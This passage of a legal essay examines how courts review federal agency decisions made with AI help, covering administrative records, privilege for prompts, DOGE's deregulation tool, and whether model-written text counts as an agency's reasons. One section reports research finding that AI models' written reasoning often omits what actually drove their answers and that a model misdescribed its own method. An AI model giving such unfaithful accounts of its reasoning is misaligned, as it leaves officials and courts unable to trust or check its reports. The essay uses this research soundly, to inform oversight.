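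Four judges still objected. In a statement published with Hurwitz's opinion, Judge Berzon wrote that the presumption of proper conduct lets a court assume that an agency followed the rule about what goes in the record, but does not establish what that rule is. She also pointed out that the warning in *Overton Park* against probing officials' minds concerned testimony given after a decision. The documents in the Walton Lake dispute already existed when the agency decided. In earlier cases, the Ninth Circuit had often relied on internal emails, drafts and draft "talking points".

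Her most practical objection was that challengers can't ask for a document if they don't know it exists. AI makes this problem worse because a conversation between one official and a chatbot may leave no trace anywhere else. A memorandum sent to six people leaves copies, replies and references in other files. In the NEH case, emails that mentioned missing attachments helped expose the gaps in the record.

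AI summaries pose a particular problem under the narrower rule. In *Montrose Chemical v. Train* (1974), a freedom-of-information case, the D.C. Circuit let the Environmental Protection Agency withhold staff summaries of the evidence presented at a public hearing on the pesticide DDT. The court reasoned that choosing which facts to include was part of the agency's deliberation. An agency could make the same argument about a model's summary, but it would then be conceding that a model did some of its deliberating, which few agencies will want to admit in court.

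The likely treatment of the six items under the two approaches is as follows.

| Material | Courts that include internal papers | D.C. and Ninth Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Score the official saw | In | Probably in, as factual material she relied on |
| Prompt that set selection criteria | In | In if the judge sees it as guidance, out if she sees it as deliberation |
| AI summary read in place of the evidence | In | Disputed, though the evidence itself is in |
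| Discarded draft | In if someone considered it | Out unless there is bad faith |
| Private research query | In if the answer informed the decision | Facts relied on are in, exploratory questions out |
| Unread log | Out | Out |

The court that hears a case can therefore determine which documents the challenger sees. Gordon listed the Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits as having upheld privilege logs for deliberative material, although the Ninth has since moved most of the way to the D.C. Circuit's position. Plaintiffs can often choose between suing at home and in Washington, and Gordon advises those who want deliberative documents not to sue in Washington.

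### Is a prompt a draft or a decision rule?

In the two stricter circuits, whether a prompt belongs in the administrative record depends on whether it is deliberative. Some prompts resemble a note to an adviser, such as "What are the strongest arguments for refusing this licence?" Others resemble a page from a staff manual, such as "Mark each application below as ineligible if the applicant has moved twice in the past year."

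The law already treats those two kinds of document differently. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975) that the deliberative-process privilege protects advice given before a decision but not the opinions that make up an agency's "working law", meaning the rules it actually applies. Young drew a similar line in the NIH case. He wrote that "'Guidance' is not 'deliberation'" and ordered the government, which had resisted, to produce the forms and guidance that staff used to assess grants.

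A May 2026 ruling supports the same conclusion, though it did not involve AI. People had asked the Air Force for records of an investigation into child abuse and neglect. According to *Court opinion issued May 6, 2026* (Blutstein, 2026), the court let the Air Force withhold questions, advice and "give-and-take discussion", but not directives from superiors to subordinates. A prompt is often a directive, although it is addressed to a program. It can also be a question that asks for advice, in which case the ruling would help the agency withhold it.

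How officials used the prompt matters most. Fox used one prompt to sort more than a thousand grants, so it worked as a decision rule despite its casual wording. If he had asked about a single grant and then read the application, the prompt would have been closer to a note. An agency has a better case for withholding earlier wordings that an official tried and abandoned, because those are drafts of a rule. It has the weakest case for calling a system prompt deliberative, because a system prompt applies to every case until someone changes it.

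At least one agency is claiming the privilege for prompts. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) withheld more than 100 documents about how its DOGE team had used AI to find regulations to change or abolish, according to Harper, who campaigns against government secrecy at the Freedom of the Press Foundation. Democracy Forward, the legal organisation where Orbea and Froude work, had requested the records. HUD argued that the privilege covered both prompts and "deliberative AI input", and Harper objects that it had no apparent precedent for this. But HUD does have an argument, because the prompts may have been an early step in thinking about policy. Its team was looking for candidates, and an agency normally has to propose a repeal, take comments and give reasons before it can repeal a regulation. HUD's position would be much weaker if officials simply adopted the model's list.

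Agencies may also cite a New York state ruling that protected a litigant's ChatGPT records, but those records were made for a lawsuit. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* describes how a lending company subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts and outputs that its former president used to prepare court papers. The judge treated them as legal work product, and the company said it would appeal. Because work-product protection covers preparation for a lawsuit, it could shield an agency lawyer who consults a chatbot after someone sues, but not an official who consulted one while making the challenged decision.

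### Would disclosure make officials less candid?

The deliberative-process privilege rests on the worry that officials will hold back frank advice if they expect it to be published. That worry applies to AI too. It is useful for an official to ask a model to attack her own reasoning, but she may stop if the government's opponents can later quote the result in court. She may also switch to a personal account, and the agency would then lose both the candour and the record.

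A privilege log discloses very little. Berzon wanted agencies only to identify the internal documents they withhold and justify withholding each one, as they already must when someone sues for documents under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Under the *Blue Mountains* rule, a member of the public who files a FOIA request can learn more than the person whose case the agency decided. In the HUD dispute, the requester at least found out that more than 100 documents existed and why the department was withholding them. Someone challenging a HUD regulation in Washington under the APA would have no right to that information without showing bad faith or some other special circumstance.

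The privilege does not cover facts, and a court can override it when a litigant's need is great enough. It also does not apply when the lawsuit is about the government's motives, as McMahon held in the NEH cases. A model's answers won't become less candid because a judge may read them. The case for protecting the official's question is therefore stronger than the case for protecting the model's reply, although the reply will often reveal the question.

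The objection is strongest for exploratory questions, where officials need to be free to make mistakes. It is weak for criteria that an agency has settled on and is applying to the public, because people can't adjust to or contest a rule the agency keeps secret.

Listing every prompt would also be slow, because a team that uses a chatbot all day may produce thousands a month, and each one would take longer to list than to write. A judge could let the agency describe a batch of near-identical prompts in a single entry.

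### Getting past an incomplete record

A challenger who suspects that the administrative record is incomplete has to overcome the presumption of regularity, the assumption that officials have done their jobs properly. In the Ninth Circuit, this requires "clear evidence to the contrary".

The Walton Lake challengers wanted the record to include more than 2,000 pages from an earlier version of the project, which the Forest Service had withdrawn after they sued. A district ranger had called the new analysis a "continuation" of the old one. But the Service had formally started again in 2019 and replaced its 2015 report on the forest's health, and Hurwitz held that one employee's description was not enough to require adding the earlier pages. An agency that reran its analysis with a newer model could similarly argue that the old outputs don't belong in the record.

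Wilkins listed three situations that would justify further inquiry:

- a credible showing that blacked-out passages hide facts found nowhere else in the record,
- an agency's attempt to add after-the-fact justifications, and
- a "substantial showing" that the record is incomplete.

Trial courts often ask the challenger to identify the missing documents and give reasonable, non-speculative grounds for believing that the agency considered them. Pointing out that chatbots are widely used won't be enough. An email that mentions "the AI summary" might be enough, as might the same odd sentence in forty refusal letters.

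An agency's certificate does not guarantee that the record is complete. In the NIH case, the official certified the record as "true, accurate, and complete", but disclosed in a footnote that it omitted thousands of pages from the grant files. He also disclosed that he was still looking for the AI records. Berzon gives a more worrying example from Nevada, where the Bureau of Land Management assumed that the record consisted of whatever its staff had put in the case file. It excluded six to eight thousand emails as deliberative without checking them individually. Nobody seems to have acted in bad faith, and she thought the mistake came to light only because the judge ordered a privilege log. An office whose staff never save chatbot conversations to the case file could leave them out of the record in the same way.

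Courts have also become less willing to take the government's word. *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and colleagues, 2026) documents the kinds of government conduct since January 2025 that have led judges to stop presuming regularity. This may help challengers for now, but it is a response to one administration's behaviour, and the legal standard has not changed.

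The challenger must also make the right kind of request. Besides discovery, Gordon distinguishes two requests. Completing the record means adding material that the agency had but left out. Supplementing it means adding material that the agency never had but that the court needs to understand the case. When a challenger combined requests for missing letters, a privilege log and new exhibits in one motion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho began by separating completion from supplementation.

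With AI, a request for the prompt the agency used is a request to complete the record, and the challenger has to show that someone considered the prompt or its results. An expert's report showing that the model misreads handwritten forms would supplement the record if the expert wrote it for the lawsuit. The Ninth Circuit allows such additions for four purposes:

- to determine whether the agency considered all the relevant factors and explained itself,
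- to determine whether it relied on documents outside the record,
- to explain technical terms or complex subjects, or
- where the challenger has shown bad faith.

A court might accept an expert's report to explain how the model works, but it shouldn't use the report to decide that the agency's scientific judgment was wrong.

The government can ask a judge to settle other issues before ordering it to expand the record. In the DACA litigation, the trial judge ordered the Department of Homeland Security to add to its record and produce a privilege log. The Supreme Court told him in 2017 to decide first whether the courts could hear the case, since a ruling for the government would make the larger record unnecessary. After that he could consider narrower additions, but he had to let the government argue privilege before ordering it to disclose a document. A challenger who wants to see the prompt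 an agency gave an AI system may therefore wait months for it.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

Challengers can also go beyond the record by showing pretext, that is, that the agency's stated reason was not its real one. The leading case is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the next census would ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act.

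The first record fitted that explanation. But three months later, the government added a short memorandum in which Ross acknowledged that he had begun considering the question soon after taking office. He also acknowledged that his department had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The trial judge ordered the government to complete the record and allowed discovery. The two sides then agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal deliberative material, which showed that Ross's staff had spent months looking for an agency willing to make the request.

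The Supreme Court held that the evidence could have supported a decision to ask about citizenship, but it sent the matter back to the department because the voting-rights explanation appeared "contrived". The Court thought the trial judge had ordered discovery too soon, but that the material later added to the record largely justified his order.

Berzon thinks the case shows why deliberative documents can't be irrelevant to every APA claim. A court that looked only at the stated reason would have upheld the census question. But the case doesn't establish as much as she would like, because the government had agreed to add the 12,000 pages and the Supreme Court never had to decide whether they belonged in the record. It also leaves challengers with a circular problem, since they need evidence of pretext to obtain the documents that would prove it. The New York plaintiffs got their evidence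 from Ross's memorandum.

A prompt could also show that the stated reason for a decision was not the real one. If the log shows that an official typed "write a safety justification for refusing this licence" a week before the safety inspection, that would be good evidence that safety was not the reason. If she typed it after reading the inspection report, it might show only that she wanted help with the writing. The Supreme Court accepted in the census case that officials may start with a preferred policy and look for legal support for it, but they may not give the public a reason that played no real part in the decision.

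### What a court can order

A court's mildest response to missing materials, as in *Camp v. Pitts*, is to ask the agency for more explanation through sworn statements or testimony. Gordon notes that courts reserve this for gross deficiencies and usually prefer to send the decision back. An official can explain what she meant by "high risk" or describe how she used a summary, but she can't add new reasons. Her memory is also a poor substitute for the summary, because she may remember that it recommended refusal but be unable to say what it left out.

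When the record cannot support a decision, courts normally send the decision back to the agency (a remand). The court must also decide whether the decision stays in force while the agency repairs it. Section 706 directs courts to "set aside" unlawful action, but judges sometimes leave a decision in force during the remand. Under the test from the D.C. Circuit's *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), they weigh how serious the defect is against how much disruption setting the decision aside would cause.

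Whether a court sets a decision aside or leaves it in place during a remand can matter more to the people affected than the ruling itself. If an agency stopped someone's disability payments based on a score it can no longer produce, setting the decision aside should restart the payments, while leaving it in place lets the agency keep withholding them as it reconsiders. The difference is smaller for a licence application, since setting aside a refusal only makes the application pending again. A judge might also leave a national safety rule in force despite a missing AI digest of the comments, if the comments themselves survive and the agency can review them properly on remand.

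Remand gives the agency a chance to decide lawfully, but it doesn't reconstruct the first decision. Officials may rerun the old prompt, perhaps on a newer model, but the answer will be evidence for the new decision and can't prove what the first official read. Remand also can't restore lost time, though delay sometimes hurts the government rather than the challenger. In the census case, the government had to print the forms, and it dropped the citizenship question within weeks of the ruling.

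Through discovery, plaintiffs can obtain material that still exists but was left out of the record by the agency. Courts allow discovery when the plaintiff makes a strong showing of bad faith, when the record is too bare to review, or when a claim, such as discrimination, depends on motive. The NEH plaintiffs obtained the spreadsheets and sworn testimony this way. An ordinary applicant with a single refused claim will seldom have the evidence to qualify for discovery or the money to pay for it.

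If the material has been lost, the challenger can ask for sanctions under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The rule covers electronic information that a party should have kept for a current or expected lawsuit but lost because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it. It applies only if the information cannot be restored or replaced, so a copy on the AI supplier's servers may defeat the motion. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than needed to cure the harm. She can presume that the missing material was unfavourable, or decide the case against the party that lost it, only if she finds that the party intended to keep it from its opponent.

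These conditions leave a large gap. An agency that routinely deletes chatbot conversations after thirty days, and gets its first hint of a lawsuit on day forty, has probably not broken Rule 37(e), though laws on government records may have required it to keep them. If the agency carelessly loses records after day forty, a court could impose lesser measures, but it can impose the severe ones only for deliberate destruction.

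The NEH plaintiffs also tried this route. Law & Crime quoted the court's warning that it would "not hesitate to impose sanctions" for discovery failures. In February 2026 the scholarly associations asked the judge to draw adverse inferences because McDonald, Cavanaugh and Fox had used the messaging app Signal for official business and had not kept the messages. McDonald had testified that he set his messages to disappear after "a matter of days", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. The associations argued that he already expected litigation by then, which Rule 37(e) would require them to prove. They also asked for their legal costs.

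An adverse inference lets a judge assume that a lost record would have hurt the government, but she still doesn't know what the record contained, which is a serious limit for AI material. If an agency destroys a prompt that sorted 10,000 claims, a judge can presume that the prompt's criteria were unlawful. But she can't tell which claims would have succeeded under lawful criteria, so the agency would have to decide all of them again.

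A separate case over deleted Signal messages shows how little a court can do once the evidence is gone. In *American Oversight v. Hegseth*, a watchdog group sued the Defense Secretary and other agency heads under the APA, arguing that their use of disappearing messages violated the Federal Records Act. It asked the court to make the government try to recover the messages already deleted. Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused in June 2025 because the group had given him no reason to believe that an order to the Attorney General "would bear any fruit" (Michigan Public, 2025).

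## Can text written by a model count as the agency's reasons?

Even with a complete record, a court reviewing a refusal letter or regulation that a model wrote must decide whether the text rationally justifies the decision, as *State Farm* requires, whether it states the ground on which the agency acted, as *Chenery* requires, and whether someone with legal authority made the decision. A judge can answer the first question by reading the text and the file, but the other two depend on what people in the agency did.

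### One letter with two possible histories

Suppose a boat owner asks a federal agency for a permit to fish near a coral reef. The statute gives the decision to the regional director. Her office has already issued as many permits as it wants to this year, so a clerk uses a model to write refusals for the sixty applications still waiting. The model's three-page letter to the boat owner cites a survey showing coral on the seabed and explains how the boat's gear would damage the coral and why a seasonal limit would not help. The clerk adds the director's electronic signature, as she lets him do with routine mail.

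The letter gives a rational justification for refusing the permit, because the survey is in the file and supports a refusal. But it doesn't state the real ground, which is that the office did not want to issue any more permits. The decision was also made by the clerk instead of the director, and the statute gave the clerk no power to make it.

Suppose the director reads the survey herself, concludes that the coral matters more than the catch, and asks the model to write that up. She checks the draft and signs it. The boat owner could receive the same three-page letter, word for word, but this time it would pass on all three questions. A judge needs evidence from outside the letter to tell which of the two happened.

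Text written by a model can count as the agency's reasons only if the official making the decision adopts it, which means reading it before she acts and accepting the reasons as her own. She doesn't have to write it herself, since officials have always signed letters that their staff drafted. In *Pintarich* (2018), an Australian court held that a computer-generated letter was not even a decision, because no official had reached a conclusion.

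An agency can also be responsible for text written by a model even if nobody considered it. In the NEH grants case, the judge held that ChatGPT's classifications "are the Government's own for constitutional purposes", as quoted by Tech Policy Press. That holding does not entitle an agency to present text nobody considered as its own careful reasoning.

### The Morgan cases

In the 1930s the Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, set the maximum fees that livestock agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents sued, alleging that he had neither heard nor read the evidence or their arguments, and had relied on what his staff told him. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Hughes wrote for the Supreme Court that "the one who decides must hear". The Court held that the order would be invalid if the allegations were true, because the statute required a "full hearing".

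He accepted that an examiner could take the evidence and "competent subordinates" could sift and analyse it, so Wallace did not have to sit through the testimony. But the officer who made the decision had to "consider and appraise" the evidence. On that reading, an agency could plausibly let a model do some of the sifting. The director who never opened the boat owner's file would still fail the requirement, because she did not appraise the evidence in it.

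The dispute returned to the Supreme Court several times. At one stage the trial court let the agents question Wallace about how he had studied the record and which subordinates he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said he should never have had to answer. Justice Frankfurter wrote that courts should not "probe the mental processes" of the Secretary, just as nobody may cross-examine a judge about how he reached a judgment.

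So an official must consider the evidence, but a challenger can rarely ask her whether she did. The 1936 duty is also limited, because it came from a statute that required a hearing, and most agency decisions don't involve one. For regulations, though, the APA itself requires "consideration of the relevant matter presented" before an agency acts.

This arrangement was easier to accept when reasons took a long time to write. A forty-page explanation was decent evidence that several people had spent weeks on the problem, and their memos and corrections usually survived. A model can write forty pages in a minute, so a document's length and polish no longer show that anyone thought about the problem. The agency therefore needs written proof that people reviewed the reasons.

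Proof that an official reviewed the model's text also helps spare officials from testifying, as written findings do under *Overton Park*. If a challenger shows that the office signed sixty letters within a minute, the presumption of regularity looks weaker. The agency could respond with a dated note of what the director read and changed.

People can also ask for this information before a rule becomes final. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher describes a public comment on a proposed federal employment rule in which his organisation, Governing for Impact, asked whether the agency had used AI and how staff had used and checked the outputs. Ascher concedes that the APA may not require agencies to disclose every use of AI, but he thinks they probably have to give a reasoned reply to comments that argue for disclosure.

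### DOGE's plan to repeal half of all regulations

In July 2025 *The Washington Post* obtained a DOGE presentation that proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations by January 2026 (newspaper's account reproduced in JL, 2025, *DOGE Builds AI Tool In Attempt To Eliminate 50% of US Government*). The tool would analyse about 200,000 regulations, and agencies would drop roughly 100,000 of them. DOGE claimed this would save 93 per cent of the human labour.

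HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), which the department later released under FOIA, describes how the process was supposed to work. Each spreadsheet row covers one section of a regulation. The tool compares the section with the statute behind it, marks whether the statute requires that section, and recommends keeping or deleting all or part of it. Staff agree or disagree. The software then drafts the proposed rule, groups public comments that make similar arguments, and drafts the final rule.

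The most disputed part of the plan is the amount of human time it allows. Ascher and Lewis write in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that DOGE allowed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated proposal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment. The HUD slides estimate the average hours needed for each regulatory section, and they give 12 minutes, down from ten hours, for analysing and answering more than 100,000 comments. That is about 0.007 seconds per comment, which rounds to 0.01. The 12 minutes for reviewing a proposal does not match the slides, which give half an hour for drafting the proposal and the same for the final rule, each down from ten hours, though half an hour is still little time.

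The instructions to reviewers matter as much as the minutes. They described the proposed eliminations to staff as "the default case". A reviewer who agreed with a deletion had to do little more than select "Agree". A reviewer who wanted to keep a section the tool had proposed deleting had to write three or four sentences explaining why it was essential, while deleting a section the tool had proposed keeping took only one sentence. A busy reviewer would therefore find it easiest to agree with deletions.

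The spreadsheet would still give a court more information than many paper files do. It has columns for each reviewer's email address, answer and explanation, and for whether the policy and legal reviews are complete. But an answer of "Agree" with no explanation doesn't show that the reviewer read the statute.

The tool's criteria could also lead an agency to state the wrong ground. Some criteria are legal, such as whether a regulation goes beyond its statute, and others are policy judgments, such as whether its costs "appear to outweigh public benefits". If the tool flagged a section because of its cost, but the agency's only published reason for the repeal was that no statute required the section, the repeal would have the same defect as the boat owner's letter.

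Officials defended the plan as a way to help staff. The slides repeat that agency policy and legal teams "Make All The Decisions" and warn that attorneys will need to edit the drafts. A HUD spokesperson told the *Post* that the aim was "not to replace the judgment, discretion and expertise of staff". James Burnham, DOGE's former chief lawyer, called the use of AI a logical way to make progress within one presidential term. The White House said it had not approved any single plan.

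Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* (2025) also offered outside support, arguing that AI is well suited to searching a huge body of regulations for duplication and departures from statute. That use is sensible if people then examine the results. But the foundation asks whether agencies will really let their staff make the decisions, and whether having a staff member check AI-written replies gives comments the consideration the APA requires.

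DOGE seems to have done much less than it planned. It claimed in its presentation that the tool had completed "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at HUD in under two weeks and had written all the deregulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Three HUD employees confirmed that a tool had reviewed hundreds of provisions or more, but the *Post* could not confirm the claim about the Bureau. One of the employees said the tool had wrongly reported that some regulations went beyond their statutes because it had misread the language.

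The HUD records don't show whether the department wrote or rescinded any rule because the tool recommended it, according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*. Ascher and Lewis note that the expected surge in repeals had not reached the White House office that reviews regulations. No court has therefore had a clear example to judge.

### Drafting transportation rules with Gemini

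The Department of Transportation also planned to use AI to write new rules. In December 2025 more than 100 of its employees watched a demonstration of Gemini, Google's family of generative models. One attendee told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations. The presenter typed in a topic and Gemini produced what looked like a proposed rule, though one employee recalled that it lacked the regulatory text itself.

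At a later meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft rule. He wanted rules to go from idea to White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published. The department did not respond to ProPublica's request for comment.

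The best defence of the plan is that staff would check the drafts, and the department has since put a version of that into writing. The *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), dated 26 August, requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used in a final action document. It also requires prompts and outputs to be destroyed automatically after seven days unless staff move them into a proper filing system as records. If staff don't do this, the department might be able to name the employee who reviewed a draft but not show what she reviewed. It is unclear whether the policy is in force, since its effective date still reads "July XX, 2026".

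Agencies are further along in using AI on public comments. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. DOT also uses AI to categorise comments and detect sentiment. Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, notes in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that contractors used to do this by photocopying comments, cutting them up and sorting the pieces. Software does this faster, and possibly better. But an agency has to answer significant arguments, and a count of supporters and opponents doesn't show whether any opponent's argument is correct.

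### What would make the reasons the agency's own?

Before modern AI, a federal appeals court wrote that responsibility for a policy decision must remain "with the agency rather than the computer". Lawyers who disagree about AI-drafted rules all quote this line.

In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, Coglianese thinks an agency can meet the requirement by validating its tool, or testing whether it does its task well. He sees nothing unlawful in using a tool that reliably outperforms people, even in theory to help make policy, and thinks refusing to use it would almost certainly be arbitrary. But he doubts that an agency can validate a chatbot's answer to a one-off policy question. His example is an answer he got from ChatGPT, that the limit for ozone in outdoor air should fall from 70 to 60 parts per billion. The Environmental Protection Agency could not check that advice against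 a thousand similar decisions, because it sets basically one national standard per pollutant. It would have to study the health evidence and compare the alternatives, as it already does.

A model can now draft the study too, which weakens this safeguard. Coglianese's chatbot offers opinions, as a taxi driver might, but a current system can collect the health research, compare several standards and write up the results. The agency would then have a much better document but still no proof that an official had weighed it. Accuracy also doesn't settle who decided, because even a tool that was right about every fishing permit would lack the regional director's authority.

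Ascher and Lewis argue that the APA plausibly requires human officials to deliberate, not only to publish text that reads like deliberation. On this view, an agency that approves a model's draft after a token check has failed to consider the problem and the public's comments. They cite an appeals court's warning that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach the duty to consider comments, and they see no reason to treat a model's skewed summary more leniently. They would also require the agency to justify its choice of model and explain how it checked the results, as agencies must already do for other technical models.

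The 1941 *Morgan* decision is an obstacle to Ascher and Lewis's argument. Officials have always approved documents they barely read, and courts have mostly declined to investigate this. A judge who asks how long a cabinet secretary spent on an AI draft will find it hard to explain why she never asked about staff drafts. Ascher and Lewis could reply that a human subordinate who writes a draft does some thinking on the agency's behalf, while perhaps nobody does when a model writes it. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, calls the arguments against merely proofreading a model's draft reasonable but "untested".

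Orbea and Froude argue that courts should examine some uses of AI more closely than others, depending on what task the AI performed, how much judgment Congress left to the agency, and whether the rule affects people's rights or safety. A law telling the Food and Drug Administration to refuse tobacco products that are not "appropriate for the protection of the public health" leaves a great deal to judgment, so a judge should ask how much of that judgment a model exercised. The judge could worry less about the use of AI under a law with detailed instructions for making companies report their use of certain minerals.

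This would direct attention to the decisions where it matters most. But judges usually defer more to an agency with broad authority, so Orbea and Froude are asking for closer scrutiny where agencies expect less. Their factors also help a judge decide how worried to be, but don't specify what an agency could do to satisfy her. And she can't apply them if the agency never discloses that it used AI.

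An agency could perhaps supply the missing evidence by putting the model's intermediate steps in the record. Ping's *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results* examines chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out such steps before its answer. The user can show it a worked example, tell it to "think step-by-step", or have it split a large problem into smaller ones and solve the easiest first. Ping thinks the steps would help only if they were accurate, detailed enough for someone to repeat, and faithful to the process that produced the answer. She finds the method promising but immature. It can improve accuracy, but a model's last step sometimes departs from the earlier ones, and the extra text can make invented facts harder to detect.

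Ping asks for too much when a person made the decision. Courts don't require an official's written reasons to match the activity in her brain, so if the director studies the coral survey and adopts the model's explanation because she finds it convincing, it shouldn't matter how the model arrived at it. But if the model chose the outcome and the official accepted it, there is no human reasoning to rely on, and it becomes important whether the model's written steps show what drove its answer.

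### Does a model's explanation show what drove its answer?

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports such a test on models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 per cent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

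Reasoning that left out the hint was longer, on average, than reasoning that mentioned it. In an agency, the hint might be a line in the system prompt stating that the department favours repeal. The model could then write at length about costs and statutes without mentioning that line.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) tests for the problem without artificial hints. The researchers asked models whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, and separately asked the same question with the two things reversed. Some models answered "Yes" to both versions and gave a plausible argument each time. The researchers found this pattern in 13 per cent of question pairs for GPT-4o mini and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Better models were far more consistent, but these simple comparisons are an easier case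 than a dispute over whether a regulation is worth its cost, where a model can argue well for either side.

Written reasoning is also more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the hint experiments with clues too complicated for the models to use without working through them in writing. The models' reasoning almost always showed that they had used the clue. A saved trace of a long calculation is therefore better evidence than the "Yes" or "No" with a few words of explanation that Fox asked for.

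Newer models may also be less likely to argue for a bad position. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes informal trials in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a system prompt telling it to be candid, generally declined to make legal arguments that were plainly wrong. The 2025 percentages show that a convincing explanation can omit the factor that changed the answer, but they come from models that developers have since replaced, so they don't measure the tools agencies use now.

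Asking the model afterwards how it reached its output gives even weaker evidence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. The model got the right answer, but when asked how, it falsely described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one.

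A model asked in court why it refused a permit two years ago would also normally have no memory of the earlier exchange. If someone gave it the old file, it would write a new justification from that file, as a lawyer new to the case would. By then, the agency may have switched to a different model. Either way, the answer would be a post hoc rationalisation like the affidavits in *Overton Park*, which were at least signed by someone who was there when the decision was made. A court would learn more from an expert who changed one fact in the original input and reported whether the outcome changed, provided the agency had saved that input.

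### How often do human reviewers catch the errors?

If a model's explanation of its own reasons is unreliable, whether the text can count as the agency's reasons depends on the person who reviews it. The evidence on how reliable reviewers are is mixed, and most of it comes from outside government.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20 per cent correctly and the most experienced 46 per cent, even though they were all looking at the scans themselves.

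Fluent text misleads professionals too. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84 per cent of those working without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those who used it.

Studies of public officials are more encouraging. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This is evidence against a particular tendency to defer to machines, but it doesn't show that people catch bad advice from either source. The civil servants also took part soon after a national scandal over an algorithm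 used to police childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually wary.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) describes staff who did catch real errors. Workers at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania saw a risk score when deciding which calls to investigate, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The workers were less likely to follow the faulty scores than the correct ones, even when overriding the tool required a supervisor's approval. They had spoken to the callers and could look up the family's history, so they had grounds to doubt a score that didn't fit that information.

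A reviewer at HUD who saw only the tool's recommendation and explanation would have had no such grounds. The employee who caught the tool's mistakes had gone back to the wording of the statute. A signature doesn't show whether a reviewer made that kind of check, and a log of how long the draft was open shows only that she had time to. A note citing the provision she checked, or a draft with her corrections, is much better evidence that she formed her own view.

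*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* advises agencies not to use a model where verifying its output takes as much work as doing the analysis. A lawyer can check whether a rule fits one court decision, but confirming that it fits every relevant decision means redoing the research. The essay treats the use of models on large comment files as an open question, and suggests testing a model on comments from past rulemakings where the agency has already identified the important arguments. It also recommends letting reviewers see the prompt. In the clerk's case, a reviewer could then see the request for sixty refusals and question it.

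## What must be saved so that one AI output can be traced or run again?

A reviewer can see the request for sixty refusals only if the system saved it. An agency can later account for an AI output in two ways. It can keep a trace, the linked logs showing every step from input to output for one use of a system. Or it can attempt a replay, running the same input through the same system again to see whether it produces the same output.

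Courts mostly need records that let them trace an output. Under *Overton Park*, a court asks what the decision-maker had in front of her, so if she relied on a model's summary, the court needs that summary and not one generated two years later. Getting a different summary when the model is run again doesn't cast doubt on the saved one. Running it again is useful for testing why the model answered as it did.

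### Following one request

Suppose the director of the fishing-permit office attaches an application and asks an AI tool, "Would this boat's gear damage the coral at the site?" Before the model receives her question, software puts the system prompt in front of it, adds any earlier messages in the conversation, and searches the agency's files for relevant passages, a step called retrieval. The search might return three pages of a 200-page seabed survey. The software joins all of this, including the application, into one long text called the context and sends it to the model.

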